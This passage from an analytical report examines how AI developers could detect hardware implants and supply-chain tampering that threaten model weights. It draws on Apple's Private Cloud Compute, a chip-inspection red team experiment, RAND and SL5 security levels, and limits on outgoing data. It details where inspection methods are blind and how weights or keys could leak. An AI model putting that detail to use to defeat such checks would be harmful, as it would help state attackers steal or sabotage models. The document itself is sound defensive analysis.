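The user's device leaves out anything that identifies the person, then sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. The load balancer, which distributes requests, picks a small group of servers without knowing who is asking, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. An altered server would therefore see a small share of requests from unknown people. To target one person, an attacker would have to compromise much of the system, or both the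 relay and the load balancer.

This works because the value of PCC's data is spread over millions of users. Every server that runs an AI model, however, needs the model's weights, or part of them if the operator has split the model across several machines. An attacker who wants the weights doesn't care which user's request an altered server handles, and one machine or group of machines may be enough. An AI developer that copied Apple's scheme would still benefit from the inspections, but target diffusion would do very little to protect its weights. Its inspections would therefore have to be better than Apple's to protect the weights as well as PCC protects user data.

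### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check a great deal about PCC's software. Apple publishes the software images for every production version and records their measurements in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A user's device uses attestation to confirm that a server is running software from that log before sending it a request. Researchers can run the software in a simulated server on a Mac, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers rewards to anyone who finds a problem with the company's security or privacy claims.

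Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid one of the security firm's researchers $150,000 under this offer for finding a path traversal flaw in PCC's code. Such a flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

No outsider can do the same for the hardware, because a simulated server has no circuit board to inspect. Apple's announcement omits the factory images, the design of the seal, the number of servers that failed inspection and the name of the outside observer. Apple's word is therefore the main evidence for the first three steps. It deserves some weight because the description is specific and Apple, which designs these servers and has the drawings, could do what it describes. But a company can follow a procedure faithfully and still miss implants, and only tests with planted parts would show how often.

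Apple also commissioned an independent examination of the controls it uses when it prepares servers for PCC, and the auditor's report covers whether those controls operated effectively over the audit period. The report is better evidence than an unsupported assertion. As in an SP 800-172 assessment, though, an auditor of controls looks for evidence that staff carried out the procedure, and would not normally dismantle servers to search for something the procedure had missed.

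The only public pictures said to show the inside of one of these machines are unconfirmed. iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a chassis that holds up to 32 boards with Apple processors. If the pictures are genuine, someone photographed an open server, but they may have done so on the production line before any seal went on, so the leak is not evidence that the seals failed. The pictures don't help outside inspectors, since nobody can confirm that the boards are free of tampering, or even that they are Apple's.

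### Whether the scheme still stands in late 2026

Apple has kept building its own servers. In October 2025, *Apple's Houston-built AI servers are now shipping, according to CEO Tim Cook* (Tom's Hardware) reported that a new factory in Texas had begun supplying Apple's data centers. A server built in Houston for an American data center doesn't cross a border after assembly, which removes several of the places where someone could intercept it, but its processors still have to travel to Houston from the chip factory.

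In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers and Nvidia accelerators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that PCC continues to operate on Apple's own processors. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, recorded the contents page of Apple's security guide, which lists a chapter on the security processes for PCC hardware. The original scheme therefore still appears to apply to Apple's own servers.

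For the Google servers, Apple describes different protections:

- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in PCC, so nobody can quietly add one or rewrite an old entry.
- Any component that could leak user data if someone compromised it must have its software attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.
- Apple does not rely only on confidential computing .

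*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes hardware that includes Google's Titan security chip, Intel processors with TDX, and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. A second root of trust is appealing because the TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with TDX. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would also have to defeat another company's chip. The ledger should stop the attacker from passing off a machine bought elsewhere as part of PCC.

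Apple's June announcement mentions no imaging, sealing or tamper switch for these servers. Google may inspect its machines in ways neither company has described, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Apple can photograph each board during manufacture because it controls production of its own servers. When it moved to Nvidia accelerators, which most AI developers use, the protections it described were records and signatures.

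### How much a picture of a board can show

Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and the methods researchers have proposed for detecting them. Ordinary photographs show colors, textures, logos and part numbers quickly and cheaply. X-rays show the connections between parts, the inside of some components, and anything hidden between the layers of the board. Software can search both kinds of image for differences.

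Inspectors usually need images of a reference sample because manufacturers' data sheets seldom describe a part's texture or markings precisely enough for comparison. The sheets also allow a range of sizes, so a part that looks slightly odd may still be within specification.

Inspectors can also measure a board's electrical behavior, such as how strongly it resists signals at various frequencies. Adding a part changes these values slightly, but so do temperature and small manufacturing variations, so a useful test has to distinguish the implant's effect from these other effects.

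Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of the natural variation between boards. Researchers mostly report whether their method caught a few attacks they chose themselves, and the attacks differ from team to team. A buyer therefore can't compare two methods or work out how likely either is to find an implant. Apple has better information about its own boards than these researchers had, but it has published no detection rate.

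Their own advice is to start with the design. If every chip proves its identity to the others and encrypts what it sends them, a part placed between them on the board cannot read the messages or change them unnoticed, whatever its size or location. Simple parts such as voltage regulators can't use encryption, so they still need physical inspection. The encryption also has to be good enough, which it was not in the memory attacks of 2025.

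Such a design forces an attacker to tamper with the chips instead of the board. Harrison and colleagues estimate that a board's features are between a hundred and a million times larger than a chip's, and that a board has at most thousands of components while a chip may have more than a billion transistors. Most attackers will give up rather than tamper with chips. The review treats chip tampering as a realistic threat only for highly critical systems with state adversaries, a description that fits an AI developer worried about a foreign intelligence service.

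### The Red Team vs. Blue Team experiment

The best public measurement of chip inspection comes from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, working with a researcher in Belgium and with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. In the study, which Endres Puschner and colleagues presented in 2023, a red team made changes and a blue team looked for them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains how it worked.

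Thorben Moos, the red team's designer, had created four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured in four generations of technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers). He had both the finished chips and the design files, which give the position of every standard cell. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that carries out one logical operation. Designers assemble a chip from hundreds of thousands of them.

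Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos made 40 small changes to the design files instead. The blue team was looking for any mismatch between the files and the silicon, so it did not matter which of the two had been changed. The team did not know what the changes were or where to find them.

The team used chemicals and mechanical tools to expose the chips' lowest layers, which contain the cells, and photographed these layers with a scanning electron microscope. The images, published in the data set *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, show the chips from the back and overlap by 10% so that software can join them. Software then laid the joined image over the design file and compared the two cell by cell.

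The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the 90, 65 and 40 nanometer chips. It missed three on the 28 nanometer chip. It also raised 500 false alarms while examining more than 1.5 million cells, about one for every 3,000 cells.

That is a good result for a university laboratory. There were about 14 false alarms for each real change, and a person can recheck a few hundred cells in a day or two. Dust was part of the problem, because one speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nanometer chip. The Bochum team expected a clean room, microscopes made for imaging chips, and better software to improve the score.

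The image of the 65 nanometer chip consists of 4,225 separate pictures and covers about 571,000 cells. Assuming, for illustration, that each picture took ten seconds, one microscope would need almost 12 hours to take them all, not counting the preparation.

#### What the test leaves out

The inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can only infer that the other chips are the same.

The search also covers only the cells, not the layers of wiring above them, so an attacker could change a connection and leave every cell in place. Cells could also differ in ways that do not show in their shape. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which examines how susceptible standard cells are to tampering, cites a 2013 paper on attacks through dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts.

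The blue team also needed the design files, and it assumed that these were correct except for the planted changes. If an insider altered the design before it went to the factory, the chip would still match its files. The test therefore addresses tampering at the chip factory or replacing a chip afterwards, but it can't help a buyer who suspects the designer.

### What has happened since

The researchers released their images and software, hoping that others would improve on the result. In their talk *Unlocking Hardware Security* at the 37th Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, Walendy, e7p and Becker listed some changes that they could not find reliably and invited the audience to try. They noted that taking the images requires advanced laboratory equipment but that an ordinary computer can analyze them.

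Their talk also explains that the public record is short because few organizations publish complete case studies, even though the industry knows these techniques fairly well. Chipmakers and government laboratories may have much better results on newer chips. No public experiment seems to have repeated the Bochum test, which planted changes and counted those missed, on the chip generations that current accelerators use.

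X-ray imaging of chips has improved. In 2024, researchers led by Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reported three-dimensional images of a commercial chip with a resolution of about 4 nanometers, fine enough to show the structures of a recent processor. They used a particle accelerator as the X-ray source and imaged only a tiny piece cut from the chip. The work shows that it is physically possible to see inside a modern chip, but it does not give a rate for detecting tampering.

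A method that leaves the chip intact would be more useful to a buyer. Silicon lets some infrared light through, and the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has proposed using this to inspect a chip from the back while it is still mounted on its board. But that light has wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometers, so individual transistors on a modern chip blur together. An inspector might spot a crude replacement because the chip is the wrong size or a large block of circuits is out of place, but would not see a few altered cells.

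### From the test chips to current accelerators

The Bochum team's misses were all on the newest technology it tested, 28 nanometers, which is many years older than that of current accelerators. TSMC makes the compute dies of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator on 4NP, a process in its 5 nanometer family. Process names no longer match a measurement on the chip, so they don't give the exact difference in size, but Blackwell's features are much smaller than those on a 28 nanometer chip, and there are vastly more of them.

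Nvidia says one Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors, split between two compute dies. To estimate roughly how the Bochum method would scale, suppose that half of each die's transistors are in standard cells and that cells average ten transistors each. Each die would then have about 5 billion cells.

| | Bochum test | One Blackwell compute die |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers | 4NP |
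| Standard cells | More than 1.5 million, on four chips | About 5 billion |
| Pictures, at the same number of cells per picture | 4,225 for the 65 nanometer chip | About 37 million |
| Microscope time, at ten seconds per picture | Almost 12 hours for the 65 nanometer chip | Almost 12 years |
| False alarms, at the same rate | 500 | About 1.7 million |

Specialized microscopes are much faster, and a laboratory could use several, so the 12 years is not a forecast. The false alarms may be harder to deal with. Nobody can examine 1.7 million cells by hand, so software would have to be far more accurate than it was in 2023 for the results to be usable. A laboratory could also inspect only the circuits an attacker would most want to change, such as the root of trust and the parts that handle encryption keys, but it would then learn nothing about the rest of the die.

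#### Memory stacks and packages

Most of the dies in the package are in the memory stacks. On the B300 version, each of the eight stacks has twelve memory dies on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. An accelerator therefore contains 104 memory-stack dies and two compute dies, and the eight accelerators in a server contain 848 dies in total.

An electron microscope images only the surface. To photograph the fifth die in a stack, a laboratory has to grind away or separate the dies covering it, and a scratch or speck at any stage may spoil a layer that nobody can image again. X-rays pass through the whole stack and can show whether it has the right number of dies and whether the connections between them are in the right places, but an ordinary X-ray machine cannot resolve the transistors.

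The base die deserves particular attention because all data the accelerator stores in that stack passes through it. It also often comes from a different company than the compute dies. The silicon that connects the stacks to the compute dies lies underneath them all, where a camera cannot see it.

Packaging of this kind weakens one assumption behind Harrison and colleagues' advice, that attackers at board level cannot get inside a chip. What a buyer would call an accelerator chip is an assembly of more than a hundred dies, made by several companies and joined together by another. Encrypting traffic outside the package does not protect data from a hostile die inside it.

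Some of the newest manufacturing processes add another difficulty by putting the power wiring on the back of the die, the side the Bochum team imaged. A laboratory would first have to remove the wiring without damaging the transistors beneath, and infrared light would not get through it.

A buyer can combine several methods, none of which reaches everything.

| Method | Destroys the part? | Useful for | Blind to |
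|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No | Extra or replaced parts on the surface of a board | Anything under or inside a part |
| X-rays of boards and packages | No | Parts between board layers, extra dies, wrong connections | Transistors |
| Electrical measurements | No | Additions that disturb a signal | Changes smaller than normal variation |
| Infrared through silicon | No | A wrong die or misplaced block of circuits | Individual cells on modern chips |
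| Electron microscope | Yes | Changed or added cells | Wiring-only changes, unless the laboratory images those layers too |

### Testing both against the pedigree requirement

SP 800-172's pedigree requirement, 03.17.05E, is the closest match to both kinds of inspection because it covers what is inside a product.

Apple's scheme would meet a strict reading of the requirement at the board level. Apple's inventory and images record what each server contains, and people who did not build the server check it against that record when it arrives. A contractor that buys from a server maker could ask for much the same. The maker would photograph every board before closing the case and send the pictures to the contractor separately from the shipment. The contractor's staff would photograph the boards on delivery and use software to flag any differences.

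Server makers might object, as Supermicro has, that their board designs are trade secrets. That objection is weak for photographs of the finished board, which show only what a customer could see by opening the server. It is stronger for X-rays, which expose the hidden wiring.

Pictures from the maker would expose parts added in transit, so they would work well against the interceptions described in the NSA documents, as long as those involved added parts and not firmware alone. They would not expose a part that was already on the board when the maker took the picture. Finding one would require comparing the picture with the design, and a contractor without the drawings would have to trust the maker to do that.

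Chips are much harder to inspect. Ross and Pillitteri's discussion of the requirement mentions the material composition of microelectronics, so NIST evidently had laboratory work in mind for some products. But even a contractor with an electron microscope could not run the Bochum test on an accelerator without Nvidia's design files, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. So Nvidia, or a laboratory it trusts, would have to make the comparison and report the result.

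A buyer could afford to destroy a few chips for testing. A factory prints every chip of a given design from the same set of templates, called masks. A change to a mask would appear in every chip printed from it, so a laboratory could find the change by destroying one chip. An order of 512 servers includes 4,096 accelerators, and losing four would cost about 0.1% of the order. If an attacker swapped dies in only a few packages, four samples would almost certainly miss them, though a swapped compute die should fail attestation unless the attacker also had the original die's keys.

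A maker that produced different versions for different customers, as Crypto AG did, could send the laboratory a clean one if it chose the samples. The contractor should therefore take the samples at random from its own delivery and keep a record of their custody until the laboratory receives them.

The requirement does not call for any of this, because it leaves the method of analysis for the agency to fill in. An agency that wants more can name a method, but "high-resolution imaging" could describe a careful comparison or photographs that nobody examines. The agency should also ask for an error rate, measured as the Bochum team measured its own: someone plants changes, the inspectors search without knowing where they are, and the supplier reports how many they missed.

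## Could an AI cluster be protected to this standard?

A large AI cluster might have 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, connected by a few thousand network switches. Its owner could comply with SP 800-172's hardware requirements cheaply if the contracting agency left the blanks in them unfilled, but doing so would do little to expose an implant. Under a strict version, a well-funded owner with cooperative suppliers could probably find most altered firmware in its servers and switches, and most parts added in transit. The owner would probably still miss changes inside the accelerators, because no public test has shown how often inspectors can find tampering in chips that advanced.

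### How many servers to open

Suppose an attacker has altered k of the cluster's N servers, and the owner opens n of them at random. If inspectors recognize every altered server they open, then approximately

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

A particular altered server has an n/N chance of being in the sample and a 1 − n/N chance of escaping it. If the owner found one altered server, it would open all the other servers, so the attacker succeeds only if all k altered servers escape.

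Inspectors will not recognize every altered server. If they recognize a share d of those they open, the formula becomes

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − d × n/N)^k

The table gives the number of servers, out of 12,500, that the owner would have to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Altered servers | Inspectors recognize all of them | Inspectors recognize half | Inspectors recognize one in ten |
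|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 370 | 740 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 6,500 | Impossible (65% if they open every server) |
| 1 | 11,875 | Impossible (50% at most) | Impossible (10% at most) |

Inspecting a small sample therefore works against an attacker who altered many servers. An intelligence service that wanted model weights might alter only a single pallet, since one server that runs a finished model may hold all the weights. An owner who fears theft by a state should plan to open every server.

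An owner who can't do that should at least spread the sample across pallets. If servers travel ten to a pallet, opening one from each means opening 1,250 machines. If the attacker had altered every server on one pallet, this sample would be certain to include an altered server, while a random sample of 1,250 would include one only 65% of the time. If the attacker had altered ten servers on ten different pallets, the two samples would be equally likely to include one.

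The second formula also assumes that inspectors miss altered servers independently of one another. That is too optimistic when an attacker uses the same implant in all of them, because a method that cannot reveal the implant in one server will miss it in every other. If the method can reveal only half of the kinds of implant an attacker might choose, opening all 12,500 servers gives about a 50% chance of detecting the implant, however many servers the attacker altered.

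### Labor, reference data and the detection rate

A thorough inspection would involve opening the server, photographing its boards, comparing the photographs and firmware with the maker's records, and closing it again. If this takes four hours per server, checking all 12,500 would take 50,000 hours, or 25 person-years.

That is a small cost for a cluster of this size. If we assume for illustration that each server costs $400,000 and each inspector $200,000 a year, the inspections would cost $5 million, or 0.1% of the $5 billion cost of the servers. A hundred inspectors could finish in about three months.

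Delay could cost much more. If the servers last five years, $5 billion of equipment loses about $2.7 million of value a day, so a three-month delay to the whole cluster would cost roughly $240 million, almost 50 times as much as the inspectors. The owner can avoid most of this cost by inspecting servers as they arrive, while builders are still finishing the halls and the power supply. Inspection would then delay the cluster only if servers arrived faster than the staff could open them.

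Inspection would have to continue after the cluster was built. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, describes hardware failures in large AI data centers as daily and sometimes hourly. If staff replaced one part an hour, they would install almost 8,800 parts a year, and any of them could contain an implant that the first inspection could not have found.

Inspectors are themselves a risk, because anyone who can open every server can add something to one. Having them work in pairs would double the labor to 50 person-years, which would still cost little.

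Labor is therefore not the main obstacle. Inspectors also need factory photographs or drawings, because without them only the maker can explain a difference between boards. If one normal server in 100 looked suspicious, inspectors without these references would have to take 125 cases to the maker and could not check its answers.

The owner also needs to know how often its inspectors succeed. Using the Bochum researchers' method, it could plant a harmless change in each of 59 servers and mix them with ordinary ones. If inspectors found all 59 changes, the owner could be 95% confident that they would catch more than 95% of changes like those. Opening the 59 servers would take 236 hours at four hours each, and the ordinary ones would add more. The test would still take much less time than the full inspection, and it would show whether the other 50,000 hours were worthwhile. But it would only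 measure how well inspectors find the kinds of change that the test team thought of.

### Accelerators, servers and network equipment

The owner can do different things about each kind of equipment.

| | Available now | Needs the maker's cooperation | Nobody appears to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Firmware attestation, tests of security features, X-rays of packages | Comparing sample chips with the design files, tamper protection for the compute dies | A check of every transistor that leaves the chip intact |
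| Servers | Opening every machine, signed parts lists from some makers | Factory photographs, board drawings, measurement of all BMC firmware | Proof of identity from cables, connectors and other simple parts |
| Network equipment | Opening every switch, attestation on some models, encrypting the traffic | Factory photographs, reference values for firmware, attestation on other models | A switch that can prove its whole board is unaltered |

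#### Accelerators

An owner can already reject accelerators that run unexpected firmware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes also testing a sample from each delivery before accepting it. Testers would check that each sampled accelerator keeps the host server out of its protected memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned code. These tests are worth doing because a documented feature may not work, but an accelerator with a hidden extra function could pass all three.

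Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators that control their own memory isolation. Current accelerators fall short of this even when nobody has tampered with them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify code. Blackwell therefore inherits the weakness that the memory interposers of 2025 exposed. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that does not need to trust the main processor.

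Destroying chips to inspect them works if every chip has the same change, but if only a few are altered, a laboratory would have to destroy many to find one. If 100 of the 100,000 accelerators were altered, it would have to destroy about 2,950 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At an assumed $50,000 each, the destroyed accelerators would cost almost $150 million, not counting the inspection itself.

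Nvidia would have to provide much of what is missing, and do so early. Thiergart and colleagues note that engineers must design security features into a chip before its final design goes to the factory. A buyer who asks for tamper protection when placing an order would have to wait for a later generation of chips.

#### Servers

Inspection is most worthwhile for servers because an inspector can see most of what an interceptor could add. Buyers can also ask for more than they could a few years ago. In 2023 the Open Compute Project started S.A.F.E., a program in which approved outside reviewers audit data center hardware and firmware and publish reports. In January 2026 it added S.O.L.I.D., which sets security requirements for particular kinds of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

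An audit like this could help a buyer avoid a BMC whose root of trust checks only part of its firmware, the flaw that Binarly found in a Supermicro board. But it examines the product, not the 12,500 units the buyer receives, so an intercepted server would have the same public report as a clean one.

The BMCs deserve the most attention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists cluster management systems among the key gaps in current standards, so an owner can't rely on those standards to protect them. The owner should give each BMC access only to the machines it needs.

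#### Network equipment

Switches are also worth opening, and there are fewer of them. Assuming 4,000 switches at four hours each, opening all of them would take 16,000 hours, or eight person-years, which an operator could manage.

Encryption can reduce how much the owner has to trust the network switches. If each accelerator encrypts what it sends and the receiving accelerator decrypts it, an altered switch between them could still drop or delay messages, but it could not read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would require this encryption for all traffic between accelerators that hold the most valuable weights. Encryption is more promising than monitoring traffic for anything unusual, because the Foundation for American Innovation finds that the volume of traffic inside a training cluster makes network inspection less useful.

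Encryption offers less protection against compromised devices at the cluster's boundary, since those devices do the encrypting or decide what may leave. There may be only a few dozen of them, so the owner can X-ray every one, compare each with units bought elsewhere, and destroy several to see what is inside. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, following the NSA's "Rule of Two", so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

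### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force ask for

In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five levels of security based on how capable an attacker each could stop. The top two are meant to stop attacks by states. Level five should stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states.

At level four, RAND's overview lists only software measures for the supply chain, such as running only software on an approved list. Elsewhere, RAND advises against trusting general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, recommends confidential computing to protect weights in use, and calls for four independent layers of security. Independent layers help against implants because if an altered part defeats one layer, another that does not depend on it should still be in place.

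At level five, RAND would accept only hardware "developed internally or by an extremely reliable source". It also asks for eight independent layers of security, regular rigorous inspection of devices, and formal verification of key hardware, meaning a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. RAND lists the inspections under physical security, and its overview does not specify whether they cover new servers. Formal verification applies only to the design, so it cannot show that a delivered chip matches that design.

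AI developers would struggle to meet the supplier rule for accelerators because even those that design their own chips usually depend on TSMC. TSMC may well qualify as extremely reliable, but RAND's overview gives no test for this.

A 2024 RAND report concluded that nobody could yet reach level five, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts RAND consulted disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought level three was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operations. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since argued for a deliberate push, writing in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem. The paper lists equipment that a developer uses among the routes for supply chain attacks.

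#### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of its standard, which appeared in March 2026. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could afford to tamper with hardware, so the draft is a better standard for judging a cluster than SP 800-172, which covers many kinds of contractor.

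The draft and SP 800-172 are easy to compare because both draw on SP 800-53. The draft includes SR-9, the tamper-protection control that SP 800-172 leaves out, and extends it to the design and manufacture of accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues justify this by noting that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. They want the protection to cover the compute cores because unencrypted data has to exist there. A device that detects tampering might erase its secrets.

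The draft also goes further on suppliers. A developer would pass its security requirements on to its suppliers' suppliers, assess all suppliers continuously, and screen people who work on critical hardware. If companies such as TSMC agreed, this would close the gap that SP 800-172's notification agreements can leave below a developer's direct suppliers.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft would have a developer inspect hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. This is stronger than SP 800-172's text, but the draft sets no inspection interval, number of units or required detection rate. A developer could X-ray two servers out of 12,500 and argue that it had followed the draft. Thiergart and colleagues describe the draft as preliminary and expect to change it substantially, so they may still add these requirements.

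NIST's July draft is less useful here because it contains no inspection rules. It warns that states target servers, accelerators and network equipment, and describes the AI supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. It also names BMCs, network cards and accelerators as places where attackers can alter firmware, which would help a contractor decide what to list under SP 800-172's firmware requirements. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says that NIST left supply chain security for a related project. NIST has put the subject on the program of a workshop on AI data centers.

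#### What AI developers have disclosed

Developers have helped write these proposals but appear to have published little about their own hardware checks. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer for their contributions, and add that this does not imply endorsement. OpenAI has published six security practices for advanced AI. The first is trusted computing for accelerators, according to *Securing AI Data Centers*, a paper by a security vendor that has an interest in selling such protections. Trusted computing would help keep weights encrypted until a verified accelerator needs them, but it would not reveal an extra part on a board.

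One informal estimate puts developers well short of the top levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level two and moving to level three, with a few perhaps starting on level four, but stressed that developers do not state this publicly. If the guess is right, a developer would gain more from fixing its network first. But hardware takes longer to change, so a developer that waits until its network is secure may find the next generation of accelerators designed without the features it needs.

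### If the data cannot leave

Some of this inspection may be unnecessary. An implant that copies weights is useless to the attacker if it can't send them out. A developer could therefore accept missing a few implants and focus on controlling what leaves the building.

RAND and the SL5 Task Force both propose limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. As one option at level three, RAND suggests limiting all output from these systems to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, for example by limiting a server to 400 kilobytes an hour. Thiergart and colleagues would put the most valuable models in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines with a hardware limit on outgoing data that would apply even if nobody noticed the theft.

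The table shows how long a theft would take at three speeds. For many models, a thief would copy less than a terabyte, because they might take a compressed version or only part of the weights. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size.

| Outgoing speed | One terabyte | 100 gigabytes | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |
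| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years | A third of a second |
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 25,000 years | 4 minutes |

The argument is strong for weights, because a hardware limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on data leaving the cluster would frustrate a thief even if every server had an implant. To protect the weights, operators would then need to trust only a few boundary devices instead of 12,500 servers.

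No usable limit on outbound data can stop a key from leaking, because the cluster has to send out some results and a key is only 256 bits long. A stolen key is useful only to a thief who also has the encrypted weights. Under the SL5 draft, a developer would move large files between weight enclaves on encrypted drives, so a state that could intercept a server could try to intercept a drive too. The developer can limit the damage by using a new key for every drive and keeping keys in hardware that does not release them. It should also guard the drives as though they were unencrypted.

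#### A cluster that serves customers

The limit is also hard to apply to a cluster that serves the public, because a limit high enough for the customers would be too high to protect the weights. If a million people each received 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes per token, the cluster would send out 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need 83 minutes to move a terabyte, and one who hid the weights in 1% of it would need about six days.

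Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models much larger than the outputs that have to leave the network. They designed it for a network with no outside connections, where a developer trains models and uses them internally. RAND wrote that organizations needed more research before they could serve customers at level five. It also reported that experts disagreed heatedly about output limits in general. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

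#### Other ways out, and harm that needs no way out

An implant with its own radio could send data out without using the network. Thiergart and colleagues would put the most sensitive machines in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The draft leaves open how much shielding the racks need. Data can also leave the building when a failed drive or board goes back to its maker, so a careful owner would destroy failed parts and give up the warranty refund.

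An attacker could also alter the device that enforces the limit while it is in transit, and so remove the limit for one selected connection. This is the best reason to spend heavily on inspecting boundary devices and to put two from different makers in series.

Finally, an attacker may want to sabotage a cluster rather than steal from it. NIST lists both sabotage and theft among the goals of states that target AI hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues expect an adversary to want to stop a rival from automating AI research. An implant that occasionally corrupted a calculation could do harm without an outgoing connection. It would also be hard to recognize. NIST notes that many defective chips already pass manufacturers' tests and then silently produce wrong answers, so staff would probably assume a manufacturing defect and replace the accelerator. Repeating a sample of calculations on other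 machines would reveal the error, whatever its cause, but would take computing time. To learn the cause, someone would have to keep the failed accelerator and examine it.

Controlling what leaves a training cluster is probably the best single protection against theft from it. The owner still has to inspect the boundary devices, and also the rest of the cluster if they are worried about sabotage or use the cluster to serve the public.

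### How governments protect their own purchases

Governments have faced the same problem for longer, and their methods start before delivery. SP 800-53's acquisition control, SR-5, suggests hiding what a system is for, buying through intermediaries, and using controlled distribution. A government can also order chips from factories it has vetted.

#### Anonymous purchasing

An agency can buy through a company that does not reveal the final customer, so someone in the factory or at the carrier doesn't know which units to alter. This protects against more than Cisco's decoy addresses did, because the seller's order records don't name the customer either.

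It would be nearly useless for the main order, which the maker would recognize by its size. It would work better for spare parts and small batches of switches. An owner could also use it to buy reference samples of standard models, which might expose a supplier that made a special version for one customer, as Crypto AG did.

#### Controlled distribution

Under controlled distribution, only vetted carriers and warehouses handle the goods, and the buyer may send its own guards. Guarding a cluster's shipments seems to take little labor. If each truck carried 100 servers, the order would fill 125 trucks. Two guards on each truck for three days would take 750 person-days, or about three person-years, compared with 25 person-years to open every server.

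Guards would have made the NSA's interceptions much harder, since the agency needed to take each shipment to a secret location. They would also produce the handover record that SP 800-172's provenance requirement calls for. But they could not refuse a customs inspection, and they would protect only the part of the route they traveled. The processors would already have crossed the Pacific at least once by the time the guards joined them. An owner could extend the protection to the flights from Taiwan if Nvidia and its manufacturers agreed to let another company's guards accompany their shipments.

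#### Approved suppliers

Governments keep lists of bidders and manufacturers that have passed an assessment. A working group set up by CISA recommended considering supply chain security when compiling these lists, which it presented as one tool among many. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using them to keep out counterfeits.

A list of approved suppliers would probably have excluded BAC Consulting, the Budapest company that supplied Hezbollah's pagers, because it had no factory to assess. Crypto AG might have passed, since it was an established manufacturer with a long record of deliveries. A list also doesn't prevent a third party from altering equipment after it leaves an approved supplier.

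#### Trusted chip suppliers

The US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry program gives government customers access to vetted chip suppliers. According to Thiergart and colleagues, private companies can use it only when contracting for the government, but it might help with some components if the government cooperated.

A developer with a defense contract might therefore qualify, possibly through the same contract that imposed SP 800-172. But a trusted factory helps only if it can make the part. Moving Nvidia's compute dies from TSMC to another company's factory would take years of engineering, if that factory could make them at all. The program is a more realistic source for simpler chips, such as a root of trust or the controller in a boundary device. Government contractors can also buy NSA-certified encryption devices, which would suit the links between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues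 consider these better than the commercial devices that their draft requires.

### Few suppliers and long lead times

The usual remedy for doubts about a supplier is to buy from a second one. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this where feasible, but accept that the market may not allow it. For accelerators, a second supplier could make theft easier. Two encryption devices in a row protect each other because the data has to pass through both, whereas accelerators work side by side and each holds some or all of the weights. If half of a cluster's accelerators came from Nvidia and half from AMD, an attacker could choose which company to target. A second supplier would still help against shortages, and against sabotage because the two halves could check each other's results.

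Scarcity also weakens the buyer's position. An owner spending $5 billion could normally insist on factory photographs and reference values, but a supplier with more orders than it can fill can sell the same servers to someone who asks for less. A buyer may prefer undocumented machines now to documented ones six months later, particularly if its competitors are accepting them. At the depreciation assumed above, a six-month delay would cost about $500 million, a hundred times the cost of the inspectors.

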